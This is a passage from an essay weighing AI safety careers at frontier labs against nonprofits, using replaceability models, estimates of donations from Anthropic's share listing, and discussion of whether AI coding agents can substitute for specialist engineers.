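Other critics object even to safety research at the labs, as in the essay *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. Labenz described a common version of the argument, which is that training models on people's ratings of their answers made them safer to use but also more useful, which attracted investment and sped up the whole field. In reply to the essay, 80,000 Hours said that a lab job can still be the best step for some people. Todd thinks the dispute depends mostly on how likely people think a catastrophe is. Those who expect one tend to want an indefinite pause, and safety work at a lab does little to bring that about.

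### Would someone else have taken the job?

The effect of one specialist's choice depends on who would have filled each job without her. Some people argue that taking a bad job at a lab does no harm, because another applicant would have done the same work. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak because a lab that prefers her to the next candidate probably expects better work from her, and more talent lets the lab do more. 80,000 Hours also considers replaceability too hard to model to rely on it much. A simple model can still show which facts would change the answer.

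Suppose her defensive work at a nonprofit would be worth *V* a year. If she turns the job down, there is a chance *p* that the nonprofit hires someone 80% as good. By taking the job, she adds

*V* × (1 − 0.8*p*).

At a lab, better models and more users make the same kind of work worth *k* times as much. But the lab would otherwise hire someone whose work is a fraction *s* as good as hers, so she adds only

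*k* × *V* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose a researcher's defensive work is worth *V* a year at a nonprofit and 5*V* at a lab, and the lab's next choice is 90% as good as she is. The lab would get 4.5*V* without her, so she adds 0.5*V* there. If the nonprofit's post would otherwise stay empty, she adds *V* there, twice as much. If the nonprofit would certainly have filled the post with someone 80% as good, she adds only 0.2*V* there and does more good at the lab. She does equal good in either job when the nonprofit has about a 63% chance of filling the post without her.

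| Value of the work at the lab (*k*) | Quality of the lab's next choice (*s*) | What she adds at the lab | The nonprofit job does more good if the chance of filling it without her is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.3*V* | below 88% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.2*V* | below 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.25*V* | below 94% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.5*V* | below 63% |
| 5 | 70% | 1.5*V* | never |
| 10 | 90% | 1.0*V* | never (equal at best) |

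Nobody has measured these quantities, so the values here are guesses. A value of five or more seems possible for finding software flaws, since Anthropic found thousands in a few weeks with a model nobody else had. For DNA screening, the value may be close to one, because the task is narrow and a lab's size helps little. For an independent test of Claude, it is zero, because an Anthropic employee can't be independent, however good her tools are.

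A nonprofit that loses a researcher to a lab is probably less likely to find a replacement if she is experienced. Fellowships attract far more applicants than they can take, so a junior research post would seldom stay empty for long. Senior evaluators are harder to find, and Labenz said in May 2026 that METR was "desperately trying to find people".

Labs also have vacancies. Fore reports that Anthropic had more than 500 open roles in August 2026, including 47 in security. If the lab's post in the main example would have stayed empty for three months without her, she would add about 1.6*V* in her first year there, more than she could add at the nonprofit. After that she would again add 0.5*V* a year.

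Replaceability reduces the harm she does as well as the good. If the lab job also speeds up dangerous AI, and so does 1*V* of harm a year, nine-tenths of that harm would have happened without her, as would nine-tenths of the good. She therefore adds 0.5*V* of good and 0.1*V* of harm, for a net gain of 0.4*V* a year. Someone who excuses a harmful job because others would do it can't also claim full credit for its benefits.

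The model leaves out what she learns. 80,000 Hours thinks that early in a career, skills and contacts can matter more than immediate results. People do leave the labs for defensive work. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance work and is now chief technology officer of UK AISI.

Suppose the specialist spends three years at the lab, adding 0.5*V* a year, and then seven years in a nonprofit post that would otherwise be empty, where her lab experience makes her 30% more productive. She adds 10.6*V* in ten years, slightly more than the 10*V* she would have added by starting at the nonprofit. But if she never leaves the lab, she adds only 5*V*. Her chance of moving to the nonprofit after three years would have to be above about 89% for starting at the lab to add more on average.

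That condition is hard to meet. About 70% of the academics who moved to industry in Akcigit and colleagues' records were still there five years later. Those records cover companies of every kind and researchers with no plan to return, so a specialist who has promised friends that she will leave may be more likely to do so. 80,000 Hours uses the term "golden handcuffs" for pay that keeps people in a job after they think they should leave.

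### Can donations pay for replacements?

Lab staff who stay can fund defensive work elsewhere. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), Anthropic's stock market listing created three large sources of donations. The table values all three at $87.64 a share, the closing price on 23 November 2026.

| Source | Approximate value | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns | $74 billion | No timetable for grants |
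| Shares pledged by employees, plus the company's matching shares | $70 billion | Most staff cannot give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Not legally binding, and the founders can be barred from selling for up to a year |

Anthropic's prospectus calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. But the founders need not lose control of the company by keeping them. Mint reports that each founder can sell or give away 98% of the shares they hold at the listing before losing a say in the special share that controls most votes.

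The money Anthropic employees give away may not go to defensive work. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* mentions causes ranging from global health to animal welfare. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* explains that donors who want to support AI safety can join a Coefficient Giving fund for it. However, there seems to be no public breakdown of what employees have chosen.

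If 1% of the employees' pledges and matching shares went to defensive work over five years, it would provide about $140 million a year. A specialist on METR's top salary costs about $442,000 a year, including 30% for overheads, so the money could pay for roughly 320 people, about three times the size of UK AISI's technical staff.

A single engineer could pay for someone else's job. Anthropic matches newer employees' pledged shares one for one, so if she gave $221,000 in shares, the total gift would be $442,000. Her own contribution would be a little over a third of the $600,000 in shares she received each year in the earlier pay example. If a nonprofit used the money to hire someone 80% as good as her who would not otherwise do defensive work, her lab job and gift would together add 1.3*V* a year, more than she would add by taking the nonprofit job herself. If the nonprofit could find nobody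 to hire, the gift would add nothing for now.

Donations can replace specialists only where the employer lacks money. NIST's AI testing centre is short of money, but a federal agency can't simply collect donations to pay its evaluators. METR is short of people, and it refuses donations from frontier lab employees to protect its independence. Donations could help biosecurity nonprofits more, since many of their recruits come from low-paid postdoctoral jobs.

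Someone also has to choose which projects to fund. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team roughly tripled over a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The funder judged that the quality of its grants had held up, which suggests that good projects had gone unfunded because too few people were available to assess them.

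A nonprofit that depends on gifts of Anthropic shares also depends on Anthropic's share price. Canelakes calculates that the company's fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares together lost about $12 billion in value between 19 and 23 November. A group that tests AI models and relies on these gifts would have a reason not to publish a finding that could lower the price further. Even if it sold the shares as soon as it received them, it would still want a gift the next year.

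Donors can also lose their fortunes. The FTX Future Fund, which supported AI safety and biosecurity, stopped work in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. The head of one animal welfare charity told the Associated Press that groups linked to the same movement have since learned not to rely on a single funder.

### Can AI agents stand in for specialists?

A small team may now need fewer engineers. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint, and the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If a nonprofit could do the same, five engineers might build what once took a large department.

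The gain would be much smaller than 45 times, because building a tool involves more than writing code. If a fraction *f* of a team's time goes on writing code and that part becomes 45 times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/45).

A team that spends 30% of its time writing code would finish about 1.4 times as fast, one that spends 60% about 2.4 times as fast, and one that spends 90% about 8 times as fast. The rest of a team's time goes to deciding what to build, checking the result and persuading people to use it.

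The amount of code is also a poor measure of progress, since an agent can write a long program where a short one would do. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, partly because demand for its models grew.

The best evidence that agents can help small teams comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, where one of the smallest teams finished fourth with AI tools writing more than 90% of its code. Todd said the bottleneck in safety research has moved from ideas to engineering, such as building systems in which one AI model monitors another, and agents are good at that kind of work.

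But Anthropic, the company with the most experience of these agents, is still hiring. In August 2026 it offered experienced software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000. This suggests that good engineers will stay expensive for a while. It does not prove that agents are poor substitutes, because a fast-growing company might want more people even if each of them did five times as much.

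Agents also speed up the labs, so outsiders do not necessarily catch up. A lab can run its best unreleased models on its own projects, while a nonprofit has to pay for publicly available ones. If Anthropic's plan to have AI improve AI succeeds, working inside a lab could become more valuable, and the nonprofit job would be the better choice in fewer of the cases in the table.

Access and judgement would then matter more than the number of engineers. Nearly all of the contest teams' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, so either company could slow independent defenders by raising prices or refusing security requests. Freely downloadable models offer some protection, since one enthusiast working alone used two of them to find a flaw that Mythos had already discovered.

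An evaluation group that uses Claude to read thousands of pages of Claude's reasoning relies on the model it is supposed to test. It could use a rival's model or a downloadable one, then have people check a random sample of the results. That still takes experienced staff. So does checking software repairs, because many faulty repairs in the contest passed every automatic test.

Agents may help most in biosecurity, because so few people know both biology and machine learning. A virologist with a good agent might build and maintain a DNA screening tool without hiring a machine learning engineer. She would know which sequences are dangerous, but she might not notice if the agent tested the tool on its own training data. A trial could measure how often that happens by giving some biologists an agent alone and others an agent plus one day a week of an engineer's time, then testing both groups'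 tools on sequences neither group has seen.
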